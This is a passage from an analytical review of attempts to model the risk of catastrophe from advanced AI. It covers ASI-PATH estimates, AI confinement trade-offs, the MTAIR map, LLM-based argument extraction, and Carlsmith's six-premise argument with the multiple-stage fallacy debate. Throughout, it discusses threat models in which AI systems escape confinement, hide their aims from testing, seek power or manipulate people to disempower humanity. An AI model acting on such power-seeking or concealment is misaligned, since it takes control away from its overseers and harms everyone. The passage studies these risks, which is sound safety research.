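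Baum and colleagues say they made the estimates with little effort, mainly for illustration, and that some could be wrong by orders of magnitude. They also set P₁, P₂ and P₆ to 1 without justification. They thought P₁ and P₆ might be close to 1 but expected P₂, the probability that somebody creates a seed AI, to be much lower. If P₂ were 0.2, all four totals would fall to a fifth of their values, and Bostrom's would still be about five times Goertzel's.

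This makes one of their conclusions doubtful. They write that even 0.10 is extremely high, so the two men would seem to agree that superintelligence is a major risk. But Goertzel's 0.10 comes from their reading of his arguments and from three parameters they set to 1. Goertzel wrote in his review that the odds of advanced AI killing everyone are "not that high". When Shapira asked him for a probability of doom, he said there was no rational way to estimate one and offered "π percent".

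### When stronger confinement increases the risk

Baum and colleagues use the model to consider how strictly to confine an AI, for example by keeping it off the internet and inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. In the original ASI-PATH diagram, the only arrow from confinement leads to the AI's chance of escaping, so stricter confinement can only reduce the risk. Baum and colleagues add that an AI may need contact with people to learn their values, so confinement could lower P₃ and raise P₄.

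Bostrom and Goertzel also disagree about whether AI should be developed in isolation or in the open. Bostrom has suggested a single international project whose scientists would be physically isolated, with one carefully vetted channel to the outside. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argued in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* that an AI in close contact with human minds is less likely to develop in an unwanted direction. Goertzel concedes that open development is dangerous in another way, because people with bad aims could copy the code.

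If confinement changes P₃ to P₃′ and P₄ to P₄′ and leaves the rest alone, it reduces the risk only if

P₃′ × P₄′ < P₃ × P₄

Baum and colleagues didn't estimate either effect, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose strict confinement reduces the probability of containment failure by a fifth but halves the probability that people succeed in giving the AI safe goals.

| Starting values | P₃ | P₄ | P₃ × P₄ | Total risk |
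|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's | 0.60 → 0.48 | 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.54 → 0.46 | 0.51 → 0.43 |
| Goertzel's | 0.50 → 0.40 | 0.40 → 0.70 | 0.20 → 0.28 | 0.10 → 0.14 |

The same confinement measure lowers the risk on Bostrom's values and raises it on Goertzel's. On Bostrom's values, people have only a 0.1 chance of giving the AI safe goals, so confinement can't reduce that chance by much. Even if it reduced the chance to zero, the risk would be 0.48 × 1, which is still less than the 0.54 without confinement. On Goertzel's values the chance is 0.6, and halving it adds more risk than the better containment removes. The two men could therefore agree on what confinement does and still disagree about whether to use it. On Baum and colleagues' weighted averages, confinement would raise the total risk from 0.25 to 0.29.

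Baum and colleagues suggest putting a large collection of human decisions and ethical reflection inside the confinement, so that the AI could learn from it without outside contact. Suppose confinement then reduced people's chance of success by only a tenth. On Goertzel's values, P₄ would rise to 0.46 instead of 0.70, and confinement would help, lowering the product from 0.20 to 0.184. A study of how well an isolated AI can learn human values would be worth paying for on Goertzel's values, because its result could change the decision. On Bostrom's values, the study would be worth nothing for this decision, because confinement is the better choice whatever the study finds.

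Other choices involve similar trade-offs. Barrett and Baum note that building a seed AI earlier could make takeoff slower and easier to contain, because hardware would be less powerful, but it would leave less time to work out safe goals. Enhanced people might keep up with a self-improving AI, but they might also build an unsafe one. An analyst who gives each intervention a single arrow will miss these drawbacks.

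### If neither expert is right

The weights on the two experts' views add up to 1 for every parameter, so one of them must be right about each. Whatever weights an analyst chooses, the total stays between 0.10 and 0.51. This range covers only combinations of two people's views, so it isn't a range for the risk itself. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that both experts could be wrong, and that including other positions could move the total almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

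Suppose a third expert puts each of the three parameters at 0.1, which gives a total of 0.001, a hundredth of Goertzel's. If all three experts are weighted equally, the parameter averages are 0.40, 0.47 and 0.52, and the total falls from 0.26 to about 0.10.

Consulting more experts wouldn't fix the structure of the tree, which allows a catastrophe only if people fail to give the AI safe goals. Baum and colleagues point out that if superintelligent minds do converge on universal values, an AI that starts with good values could also drift towards bad ones, but the tree leaves this out. Suppose every AI converged on the same values, whatever its starting values, with a 0.5 chance that they were unsafe. P₄ would no longer matter, and with Goertzel's other values the total would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 instead of 0.10. The convergence theory, which lowers the risk in the current tree, could therefore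 raise it in a tree that included drift.

The tree also leaves out what Goertzel told Shapira worried him most, the period between the first human-level AI and superintelligence. Rival leaders could use AI systems they control to pursue dominance, and the result could be catastrophic even if no AI seized power for itself. Giving Goertzel's answers more weight lowers the total but does not add this risk, because Baum and colleagues used only his answers to questions already in the tree.

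## Maps of the AI risk debate, drawn by hand and by machine

Baum and colleagues drew their tree first and then placed Bostrom's and Goertzel's answers in it. Other researchers have started from the debate and tried to map the questions that divide people. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah did this in 2019 for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people in charge of them intend. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes “Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment”* (2019), a notice from the Berkeley research centre where Shah was a doctoral student, describes their work as a map of controversial hypotheses and how they relate to each other.

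Each hypothesis is a question on which researchers disagree. Will the first AI that matches people at almost all economically useful thinking behave like a single agent with a goal? Will it arrive through a sudden jump in ability? Can today's machine learning get there without a fundamental change? Arrows run from each possible answer to other hypotheses, scenarios and kinds of research. Someone who expects a goal-directed agent whose failures would be nearly impossible to spot in advance has reason to favour research that aims at something close to a proof of safety. Fixing problems as they appear makes more sense if one expects gradual progress, or separate AI services instead of one agent.

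Cottier and Shah left out premises that the AI safety community already accepted, such as Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. That makes sense for a map of disagreements, but assigning probabilities to the boxes wouldn't give the total risk, because the missing premises could also be false. Agreement within one community is weak evidence that a premise is safe to omit. Goertzel, for example, thought Bostrom's claim was a poor guide to the AIs people would actually build.

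### From hardware to catastrophe

In 2021 a larger group began publishing an expanded version called Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR). Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the project, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory paid for its first year. The team built the map in Analytica, a program for making quantitative decision models, and divided it into modules that each contain a smaller network. In their introduction, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, they call the map preliminary and ask readers for criticism.

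Most of the map concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can perform, or quickly learn to perform, almost all the economically relevant information processing that people do.

| Part of the map | Main questions | What informs the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | How hard is it to build and improve intelligence? | Trends in hardware, AI research and neuroscience, and analogies such as human evolution |
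| Routes to HLMI | Which method gets there first, and when? | The inputs, and whether developers are racing |
| Takeoff | Does progress jump or accelerate, and do many projects share it? | The route taken, and how many breakthroughs remain |
| Alignment | Does HLMI have goals its developers didn't intend? | Takeoff, the goals AI picks up in training, and the success of safety research |
| Failure modes | How does this lead to catastrophe? | Misalignment, the lead of the strongest project, and society's dependence on AI |

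The team's takeoff modules separate two events that people often confuse. In an intelligence explosion, HLMI speeds up the research that improves HLMI. A discontinuity is a sudden jump in ability around the time of the first HLMI, and it doesn't require AI to improve itself. For example, a 99% complete computer copy of a human brain might have very few of the abilities of a finished one.

Misaligned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires three conditions: somebody builds HLMI, nobody has found a way to align it beforehand, and people can't correct its behaviour as they go. The safety research agendas address the second and third.

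Misaligned HLMI could lead to catastrophe through a decisive strategic advantage, as in Barrett and Baum's tree. People could also lose control without any project dominating the rest. AI systems may pursue crude substitutes for what people want until civilisation is far off course, or many systems may seek influence and eventually take power together.

The team also includes two paths that don't require misaligned AI. Competing groups could use obedient AI to fight over resources until they had destroyed most of what they valued, or the leaders of the strongest project could use obedient AI to cause a catastrophe. These are close to Goertzel's worry about rival leaders, which Barrett and Baum's tree did not include. They affect the ranking of interventions as nuclear war did in Barrett's asteroid example. Alignment research could succeed completely without reducing the risk from either path,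 while an agreement among governments might reduce both.

### Following one crux to a research agenda

One of MTAIR's cruxes is how many fundamental breakthroughs still separate today's AI from HLMI. The team assumes that the remaining breakthroughs are roughly equal in size. If only a few remain, the last one could take AI from far below HLMI to HLMI in one step, but if many remain, the last one would add little to systems already almost as capable. As a middle estimate of how many remain, the team planned to use the number made so far, which they put at perhaps three major paradigms and ten times as many smaller advances, such as the transformer (the design behind current language models).

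A sudden jump is more likely if few breakthroughs remain. After a jump, people would have less time to notice dangerous behaviour and fix it, so it would matter more that the system was already aligned. In the map, this strengthens the case for research designed to work the first time. MTAIR's main example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work on the theory of highly reliable agents.

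With many breakthroughs left, progress is more likely to be gradual, and research that keeps AI open to correction becomes more useful. The agenda that MTAIR covers in most detail, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), belongs here. In IDA, a person works with several copies of an AI, developers train a new AI to imitate the whole team, and then they repeat the process with the new one. The map counts IDA as successful only if three conditions hold:

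- The research is finished before somebody builds HLMI by another method.
- The resulting systems can compete with others on training cost, running cost and ability.
- A system that did perfectly on the training objective would do what its overseers intend.

The crux also has a second, opposing effect. If few breakthroughs remain, HLMI is probably close, and slow theoretical research may not be finished in time. A funder who believes that few remain therefore has one reason to prefer the theory of reliable agents and one reason to avoid it. Weighing these reasons requires probabilities that the map doesn't contain.

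MTAIR mostly gives each research agenda its own path to success, so its layout doesn't fit work that could help several agendas at once, such as tools for seeing how an AI system works internally. The team described this part of the map as much less finished than the rest, partly because researchers had often not explained how their work would reduce the risk.

To show what they needed, the team wrote a statement for an imaginary agenda whose researchers give themselves a 5% chance of a workable method within five years and 10% within twenty, rising to 20% and 30% with more resources. A funder could use numbers like these to work out what extra money would achieve. One researcher replied by carefully explaining that his own agenda would matter if people build AI that learns as the brain does. He gave no probabilities and doubted that they were relevant to decisions, since he thought people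 should prepare for both brain-like AI and AI like today's. Preparing for both is reasonable if there is enough money, but his answer doesn't help a funder who can afford only one.

### Arrows that inform and arrows that cause

An arrow on MTAIR's map means that information about one box helps to estimate the next. Only some of the arrows also represent causes, and these look the same as the rest. One arrow leads from the date of HLMI to the number of remaining breakthroughs, because if HLMI is coming soon there can't be much left to discover. Any causal influence would run the other way, from the number of breakthroughs to the date.

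Arrows like this work well for forecasting but can lead to wrong conclusions about an intervention. In an example with invented numbers, suppose it is equally likely that few or many breakthroughs remain. The probability that HLMI arrives by 2040 is 0.8 if few remain and 0.2 if many do. The probability of a sudden jump is 0.6 if few remain and 0.1 if many do, so its overall probability is 0.35.

A forecaster who learns that HLMI won't arrive by 2040 should conclude that many breakthroughs probably remain. The probability of "few" falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the probability of a jump falls to

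0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20

Now suppose that governments ban HLMI until 2040. The ban is no evidence about how many breakthroughs remain, so the probability of a jump is still 0.35. An analyst who simply entered the later date into the map would credit the ban with removing 0.15 of risk that it leaves in place. (The ban might still help in other ways, for example by giving safety researchers more time.)

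Pearl's rule of deleting the arrows into whatever people set wouldn't prevent the mistake, because the misleading arrow leads out of the date. An analyst would first have to reverse that arrow, so that it runs from the breakthroughs to the date. Before using MTAIR to predict an intervention's effect, the analyst would have to check that every arrow between the intervention and the catastrophe runs from cause to effect. The arrows around the research agendas are probably the easiest to check, because more investment really can cause research to finish sooner.

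### Why the map stayed mostly without numbers

The MTAIR team planned to turn the map into an argument model by collecting probabilities from experts and running Monte Carlo simulations. These would estimate the probability of HLMI by a given date, of each kind of catastrophe, and of each research agenda preventing one. Users could replace the experts' numbers with their own and see, for example, how the value of an agenda changes if hardware improves faster. The team also wanted to include doubts about the model itself, such as the unreliability of long-term forecasts, so that its results wouldn't look more certain than they were.

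Much of this remained a plan. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the team's summary report, explains the map and describes an "initial software-based implementation" that can accept probability estimates. Carlsmith's much smaller argument did later get a numerical version in Analytica.

The team held back from asking experts for probabilities because the experts might not have been answering the same questions. A forecast of when HLMI will arrive is hard to use if people mean different things by HLMI or reject the concept. The problem is worse for mesa-optimisers, AI systems that develop goals of their own during training. Researchers who worry about them disagree about the definition, and others may not know the idea well enough to give an estimate. Asking only the researchers who worry would bias the result.

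The team therefore began with a card-sorting exercise borrowed from anthropology. An expert sorts AI safety terms into groups and explains the choices while an interviewer asks questions. When the team described the exercise in 2021, they had tried it only among themselves and had found no way to present the results except through long qualitative discussion.

Experts may also disagree about whether an arrow should connect two claims, and averaging their probabilities then gives a result that matches neither view. The number of questions they must answer also grows quickly as claims gain more parents. A yes-or-no claim that depends on n other yes-or-no claims needs 2ⁿ conditional probabilities, so a claim with three parents needs eight and a claim with five needs 32. The people best able to answer are often leading researchers with little time.

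### Turning prose into a network

Language models could do some of this work much faster. The author of *AMTAIR*, a thesis project whose name stands for Automating Transformative AI Risk Modeling, built a system that turns a document into a Bayesian network. It works in these steps:

1. A program cleans up the document and finds the parts that contain arguments.
2. A language model picks out the claims and arranges them in an indented outline, with causes listed under their effects.
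3. A program works out which probabilities the network needs and writes a question for each one.
4. The language model answers the questions.
5. Programs check the result for loops and errors, build the network, and display it as an interactive diagram.

The model produces the outline and the probabilities in separate steps so that a person can correct the outline before numbers are added. It is also instructed to look for causes and effects when it writes the outline. If the model did this perfectly, the network would avoid MTAIR's problem with arrows that show what informs a claim rather than what causes it. But writers often mix causes with evidence in the same paragraph, so a reviewer still has to check the arrows.

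The first test used three sentences saying that rain wets the grass, a sprinkler wets the grass, and people usually don't run the sprinkler when it rains. AMTAIR produced the right three claims and three arrows, but its probabilities were inconsistent. The published output gives a 0.448 probability that the sprinkler is on and a 0.322 probability that the grass is wet. The conditional probabilities in the same table imply 0.322 for the sprinkler and 0.453 for the grass, so the two values seem to have been swapped. Each claim's probabilities still add up to 1, so checking the sums wouldn't reveal this.

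The second test was Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. AMTAIR turned it into a network of 23 claims and 29 arrows, with more than 100 probability questions. The system took minutes, and the author estimates that the same work might take an expert days by hand. The thesis reports high agreement with human readers on the main chain of causes but gives no figures.

For a human comparison, two people experienced in formal logic independently mapped another paper, by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, on how near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. Each took four to six hours. They agreed almost completely on the main claims and connections, but some of their probabilities differed by up to 30 percentage points. This fits Pearl's observation that people find it easier to judge whether claims are connected than to assign probabilities.

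The author had worried about building personal intuitions into the system through its instructions and was relieved by this result. The relief seems premature, because the comparison measures how closely two readers agreed with each other and doesn't measure AMTAIR's agreement with either of them. The thesis leaves full validation to future work.

The author also sketches how such a network could be used to judge a policy. In the example, governments require a safety certificate before a company can deploy an AI system. This lowers the probability of deploying a misaligned system from 0.7 to between 0.1 and 0.2, and the total risk from about 5% to about 1.2%. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the assumption that certification would be 80–90% effective, which the author bases loosely on regulation in other fields. Extracting Carlsmith's argument more accurately wouldn't improve that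 assumption.

### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to find where opposing arguments about AI risk diverge, without trying to estimate the risk. They analysed almost every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The models summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI, then broke the summaries into conclusions and premises. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk.

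The method sorts premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic argument on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. This gave 9,182 pairs on existential risk, of which the models classified 7,526 as having incompatible conclusions. In each incompatible pair, the models searched for premises that contradicted each other, and marked a disagreement as a "root" if it didn't depend on any of the others.

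The table shows how often each type of premise was the source of a disagreement. The figures in brackets show how common each type was among all premises in the arguments.

| Topic | Causal claims | Forecasts | Current facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 40% (29%) | 26% (11%) | 19% (39%) |
| Employment | 38% (29%) | 48% (19%) | 8% (34%) |
| Human relationships | 42% (24%) | 11% (12%) | 7% (34%) |

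Facts made up a large part of what the speakers said but a much smaller part of their disagreements. In the debates on existential risk and employment, value judgements were also less common among the disagreements than among the premises. Value judgements seemed to matter more in the debate about relationships with AI companions, though that sample was too small to be sure. Koçak and colleagues conclude that people can update their forecasts as evidence accumulates and narrow causal disagreements through research, but that disagreements about definitions and values call for translation, reframing or negotiation.

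Some claims fit more than one type, so the percentages are less exact than they look. For example, the models classed "With existential risks, there is no second chance" as a current fact, although it could equally be a forecast or part of what "existential" means. The percentages also may not hold for researchers or the public in general, because the speakers are all guests on one podcast.

One comparison pairs the AI researcher Yann LeCun with Yampolskiy, Baum and Barrett's co-author. LeCun thinks that people can manage the risks through gradual development and countermeasures, and Yampolskiy thinks that permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. The models found seven disagreements between them, three of which were roots:

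- Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- Could well-behaved AI systems stop rogue ones before the damage is permanent?
- Do past successes with countermeasures apply to a disaster that nobody can recover from?

Four more disagreements, such as whether developers can make an AI reliably obedient, depended on the first root. That root is similar to the takeoff question on both hand-drawn maps, so the podcast interviews led to a question that specialists had already singled out.

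A root disagreement isn't necessarily a crux, however. The models tested whether settling it would resolve other disagreements, not whether it would change anyone's conclusion. LeCun supports his conclusion with three parallel arguments, so he might stop believing that progress will be gradual and still think the risks manageable. Finding a crux would require asking him.

### When the machine adds what the author left out

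A map made this way may contain connections or numbers that its supposed author never accepted. AMTAIR is especially open to this objection. The lawn description contains no numbers, so all the probabilities in the first test came from somewhere else, perhaps from the many textbook versions of the example. For Carlsmith's report, the thesis says that the language model used his estimates where he gave them and "inferred reasonable values elsewhere". But the printed instructions for this step tell the model to estimate each probability from the outline and the list of questions, and they have no place to insert the original text.

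The outcome can differ a lot from the author's view. In the published excerpt, the probability of an existential catastrophe is 0.05, but there is also a 0.208 probability that AI permanently disempowers humanity and a 0.95 probability that this would be an existential catastrophe. Together these imply a risk of about 0.20, four times the stated total. A funder who valued an intervention using the conditional probabilities would get a very different answer from one who used the total, and both might attribute their answers to Carlsmith.

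In the thesis's *Discussion* chapter, the author concedes that extraction will miss some of an argument's subtleties, but replies that people can review the outline before the numbers are added, that every intermediate step stays readable, and that repeated extractions can reveal where a text is ambiguous. The author adds that people rarely map complex arguments at all, so an imperfect map may still be an improvement. In response to the objection about false precision, the author says a result should be stated with its conditions, for example that the risk is 0.05 "given Carlsmith's model assumptions".

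These replies support the outline better than the probabilities. A reviewer can check an arrow against the passage it came from, but no passage states the inferred probability. Attributing that probability to Carlsmith would be misleading, even with the conditions attached. A language model's own forecast may be useful, but it needs a label that distinguishes it from the author's. The chapter recommends expert oversight and lists tests the system still needs, using contradictory or deceptive texts.

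Koçak and colleagues' method uses no probabilities, so it doesn't invent any, but it does add premises. Three-quarters of the conclusions rest on at least one premise that the models supplied because the speaker had left it unstated. Yampolskiy, for instance, compared permanent AI safety to keeping complex software free of bugs for a century or more, and the models added that nobody has ever done this, which he would probably accept. Adding premises is riskier when an argument has a real gap, because the method assumes that speakers mean to be coherent and may therefore repair a mistake instead of recording it.

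They defend the additions by arguing that speakers often take their values for granted, so anyone who analysed only explicit statements would mistake silence for agreement. They also had two doctoral students check the results. The students first extracted the arguments from thirty summaries themselves, then judged the models' versions. At least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of the 109 arguments in the November 2025 output. With new output in June 2026, both students accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation and found nothing fabricated.

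This is better evidence than AMTAIR has, but it covers only part of the process. The students worked from summaries written by language models, so they couldn't have noticed mistakes in summarising the interviews. The second round reused the first round's thirty summaries, which may have made the improvement look larger than it would on new material. The check also didn't cover the later steps that the table's percentages depend on, in which the models decided whether two arguments conflicted and why.

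A more direct test would be to show people the maps of their own arguments. Koçak and colleagues designed their method to work without the speakers' participation, which lets them compare hundreds of interviews. But a small sample of speakers could say which of the added premises they accept, and Carlsmith could say whether he agrees with the probabilities that AMTAIR inferred.

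## Carlsmith's six premises and the dispute over multiplying them

Carlsmith's own calculation is much simpler than the network AMTAIR made from his report. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote in 2021 while working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, he assigns a probability to each of six premises and multiplies the probabilities to get about 5%. Open Philanthropy then invited reviewers to give their own. The reviewers' results ranged from almost zero to more than 75%, and some of them objected to the multiplication as well as to the numbers.

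### The six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system does better than the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes plans to pursue objectives, and it understands what it could do with power over people. Since power helps with most objectives, Carlsmith expects such a system to have reasons to seek it. If its objectives are faulty, it may seek power in ways nobody intended.

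Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true, and the last column multiplies the probabilities up to that row.

| Short name | Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
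| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith is unsure about incentives mainly because collections of specialised systems could perform most tasks without any of them planning strategically. On alignment difficulty, he thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would catch many problems. But some systems might hide their aims, and competition might push companies to deploy systems they had doubts about. If alignment is hard and people want these systems anyway, he thinks serious failures are much more likely. He still leaves a 35% chance of avoiding them, mostly because he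 expects smaller accidents to provide warnings first. A trillion-dollar disaster would also leave people a chance to regain control, since it would cost only about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina.

Carlsmith calls the estimate unstable. Using low and high values for the premises, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the premises in the update, but raising the probability of the disempowerment premise from 40% to 80% would by itself bring the total above 10%.

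### What the reviewers disagreed about

The *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked for rough probabilities and noted that the claims were imprecise. The report's twelve reviewers gave overall probabilities ranging from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median was about 3%. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, answered the same questions and gave an overall probability of 1%.

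The last column of the next table keeps Carlsmith's other five numbers and replaces one with the reviewers' lowest and highest answers.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewers | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's total at the reviewers' extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% | 0.8–7.8% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20–90% | 90% | 1.3–5.8% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1–80% | 58% | 0.01–10.3% |
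| High-impact failures | 65% | 10–95% | 25% | 0.8–7.5% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5–95% | 5% | 0.06–12.2% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50–98% | 40% | 2.7–5.3% |

(The reviewers' column leaves out Soares's answers to premises he had merged. It also leaves out an anonymous academic's answers on disempowerment and catastrophe, which were far below 1% and may partly reflect a misreading.)

The answers on alignment difficulty and disempowerment have the widest ranges, but Thorstad gave the lowest answer on both. He doubted that AI systems would have general reasons to seek power and that people could permanently lose power. Without his answers and the anonymous academic's, the estimates vary about ninefold on timelines and high-impact failures, about fivefold on alignment difficulty and disempowerment, and only about twofold on incentives and catastrophe.

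People can reach the same overall estimate for very different reasons. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both put the risk at about 2%. Wallace gave APS systems only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070, but a 95% chance of high-impact failures if the earlier premises held. The engineer put these chances at 90% and 10%, expecting warnings and corrections to prevent serious failures. News that APS systems were close would therefore raise Wallace's estimate of the risk much more than the engineer's.

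The superforecasters' estimates follow a similar pattern to the engineer's. They considered both APS systems and hard alignment more likely than Carlsmith did, but they were much more confident that people would contain the damage. Carlsmith replied that their written arguments hadn't moved him much, and that he was unsure how far to defer to forecasters on questions this far in the future.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

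The standard example used to object to Carlsmith's method is a forecast about Donald Trump. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

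*Multiple-Stage Fallacy* concedes that Silver's low starting estimate may have been reasonable. His likelier mistake was to assume that a candidate who had survived four stages would still face even odds at the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the fallacy, suspected that Silver had judged the later stages using his picture of Trump in 2015. In a passage that Jeff Kaufman discusses in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky says that each stage should be judged by picturing a world in which Trump has already passed all the earlier ones.

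Yudkowsky gives three reasons why multiplying the probabilities of the steps can produce too low an estimate. People don't update enough on the earlier steps when they assign probabilities to later ones. They forget that the outcome could happen without some of the steps. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a longer list of steps gives a smaller product whatever the list is about.

Updating can matter a lot when two steps have a common cause. Suppose there is a 25% chance that alignment is a hard problem, and that ordinary training and more sophisticated methods each fail 90% of the time if it is hard and 10% of the time if it is easy. Each then fails 30% of the time overall. Someone who considers them separately will multiply 30% by 30% and put the chance that both fail at 9%. But if ordinary training has failed, the probability that the problem is hard rises from 25% to 75%. The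 sophisticated methods then fail 70% of the time, so the chance that both fail is 30% times 70%, or 21%.

These numbers are invented, but a recent dispute has the same form. A blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog divided the argument for AI doom into five steps, including a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align AI and a 30% chance that better methods then fail too. His total was 2.6%. Raising the second 30% to 70% would make it 6%. He knew about the fallacy, said he had conditioned on the earlier steps, and pointed out that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying when they should. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at Soares's institute, answered that intending to condition doesn't guarantee having done it. Harms also listed routes to doom that the five steps omit, such as a gradual loss of influence to AI systems that outcompete people.

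Soares applied the objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If people put each step near 50% to look reasonably uncertain, the answer is pulled towards 1.6% with six steps and 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, so Soares worried that the number of steps had largely determined it. Soares's own answers give this some support, since he got 77% using a version with three premises and 69% when he quickly filled in all six.

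Other reviewers noticed the same thing. Multiplying Daniel Kokotajlo's six answers gives 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, and he cited the fallacy as a reason for the gap. In the discussion under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Ben Garfinkel wrote that his own total of 0.4% had surprised him, because he would have guessed closer to a couple of per cent. He thought the long chain might have biased him downwards even if the argument does need that many steps. Carlsmith agreed that this was possible.

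The superforecasters' six group answers multiply to 0.2%, well below their total of 1%. This gap isn't further evidence, because a group's typical answers needn't multiply to its typical total, even if every member multiplies correctly. Among the reviewers the gap goes the other way, since their median answers to the six questions multiply to about 9% and their median total is about 3%.

### Carlsmith's replies, and the opposite mistake

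Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. He warns in his report that a short argument can hide steps that a long one would reveal, and in an appendix he reduces the six premises to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. This is a weak test, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps.

Carlsmith's reply to Soares is more persuasive. He wrote that some outcomes do require many separate things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. A modeller should include every step the outcome needs and no others. If several steps share a common cause, that cause should be its own premise. He suggested a fast takeoff and general incompetence in society's response as possible common causes, though his six premises don't include either.

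Carlsmith doubted that missing routes held more than half of the risk, because nearly every story of an AI takeover involves a trillion dollars of damage on the way. There are two reasons to question this. First, Soares thought that an AI capable of that much damage could probably kill everyone, so few failures would stop between a trillion dollars of damage and extinction. That would make disempowerment close to certain once high-impact failures had happened, and Carlsmith said he was considering a higher number for this reason. Second, participants at a workshop on the argument described takeovers that might cause little visible damage, for example if an AI gained its resources legally or through manipulation. Someone who takes the premise literally would give these scenarios no weight.

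The workshop also found the high-impact failures premise hard to estimate. If alignment is difficult but possible, careful developers might already have deployed safe systems that help defend against dangerous ones. In other scenarios, there are no safe systems, or one dangerous system improves too quickly for anyone to respond. A single conditional probability has to average over all these scenarios, which few people can do reliably in their heads.

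Listing conditions for survival can make the estimated probability of disaster too high in the same way. In Soares's example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and the research culture is competent. Multiplying illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that people might survive without one of the three, for instance if a mediocre research community faced an easy problem. With six such conditions at 50% each, the chance of disaster would be 98%.

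A list of routes to disaster has this problem too, especially if the routes share causes. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one disaster. If all ten would happen together because they depend on the same failure, the chance is still 10%. Harms, who thinks the danger from AI is very high, gives the example of someone who assumes a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of a century because 99% sounds modest. That person ends up with a 63% chance that it kills everyone.

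### Experiments on breaking questions into parts

Experiments can partly settle whether to decompose a question. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, studied estimates that people make by multiplying parts, such as estimating the number of pianos in a city from the number of households and the share that own one. They first reanalysed two earlier studies, in which decomposition had improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers but not on six other problems. They then collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten new problems, and decomposition again helped when the answer was extreme and uncertain.

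The risk of an AI catastrophe is uncertain and may be extreme, so this is mildly encouraging for Carlsmith. But a person can estimate the numbers of households and pianos separately, whereas estimating each of Carlsmith's probabilities after the first requires imagining a future in which the earlier premises came true.

Another study, *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, tested conditional probabilities directly. Graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either by giving a probability outright or by first considering a related event. They filled in the questionnaire more than once to measure consistency. Accuracy was measured with a quadratic scoring rule, which penalises probabilities more heavily the further they are from the truth. The conditional method produced more consistent and more accurate probabilities.

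This supports conditional judgement more than it supports Carlsmith's chain. The usual way to judge a claim A through a related event B includes the case where B is false:

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)

A chain of necessary premises sets the second term, which would contain the missing routes, to zero at every step. Better consistency wouldn't fix the fallacy either, because Yudkowsky's complaint is about errors that all push the same way. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* works out how random errors in the parts affect the random error in the result.

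Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, report a bias in the other direction: people often overestimate the probability that several things will all happen. So either of Garfinkel's numbers could be the biased one, the couple of per cent he expected or the 0.4% his premises gave. We can't tell which from these experiments, because nobody can score an estimate for 2070 yet.

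### The argument in Analytica

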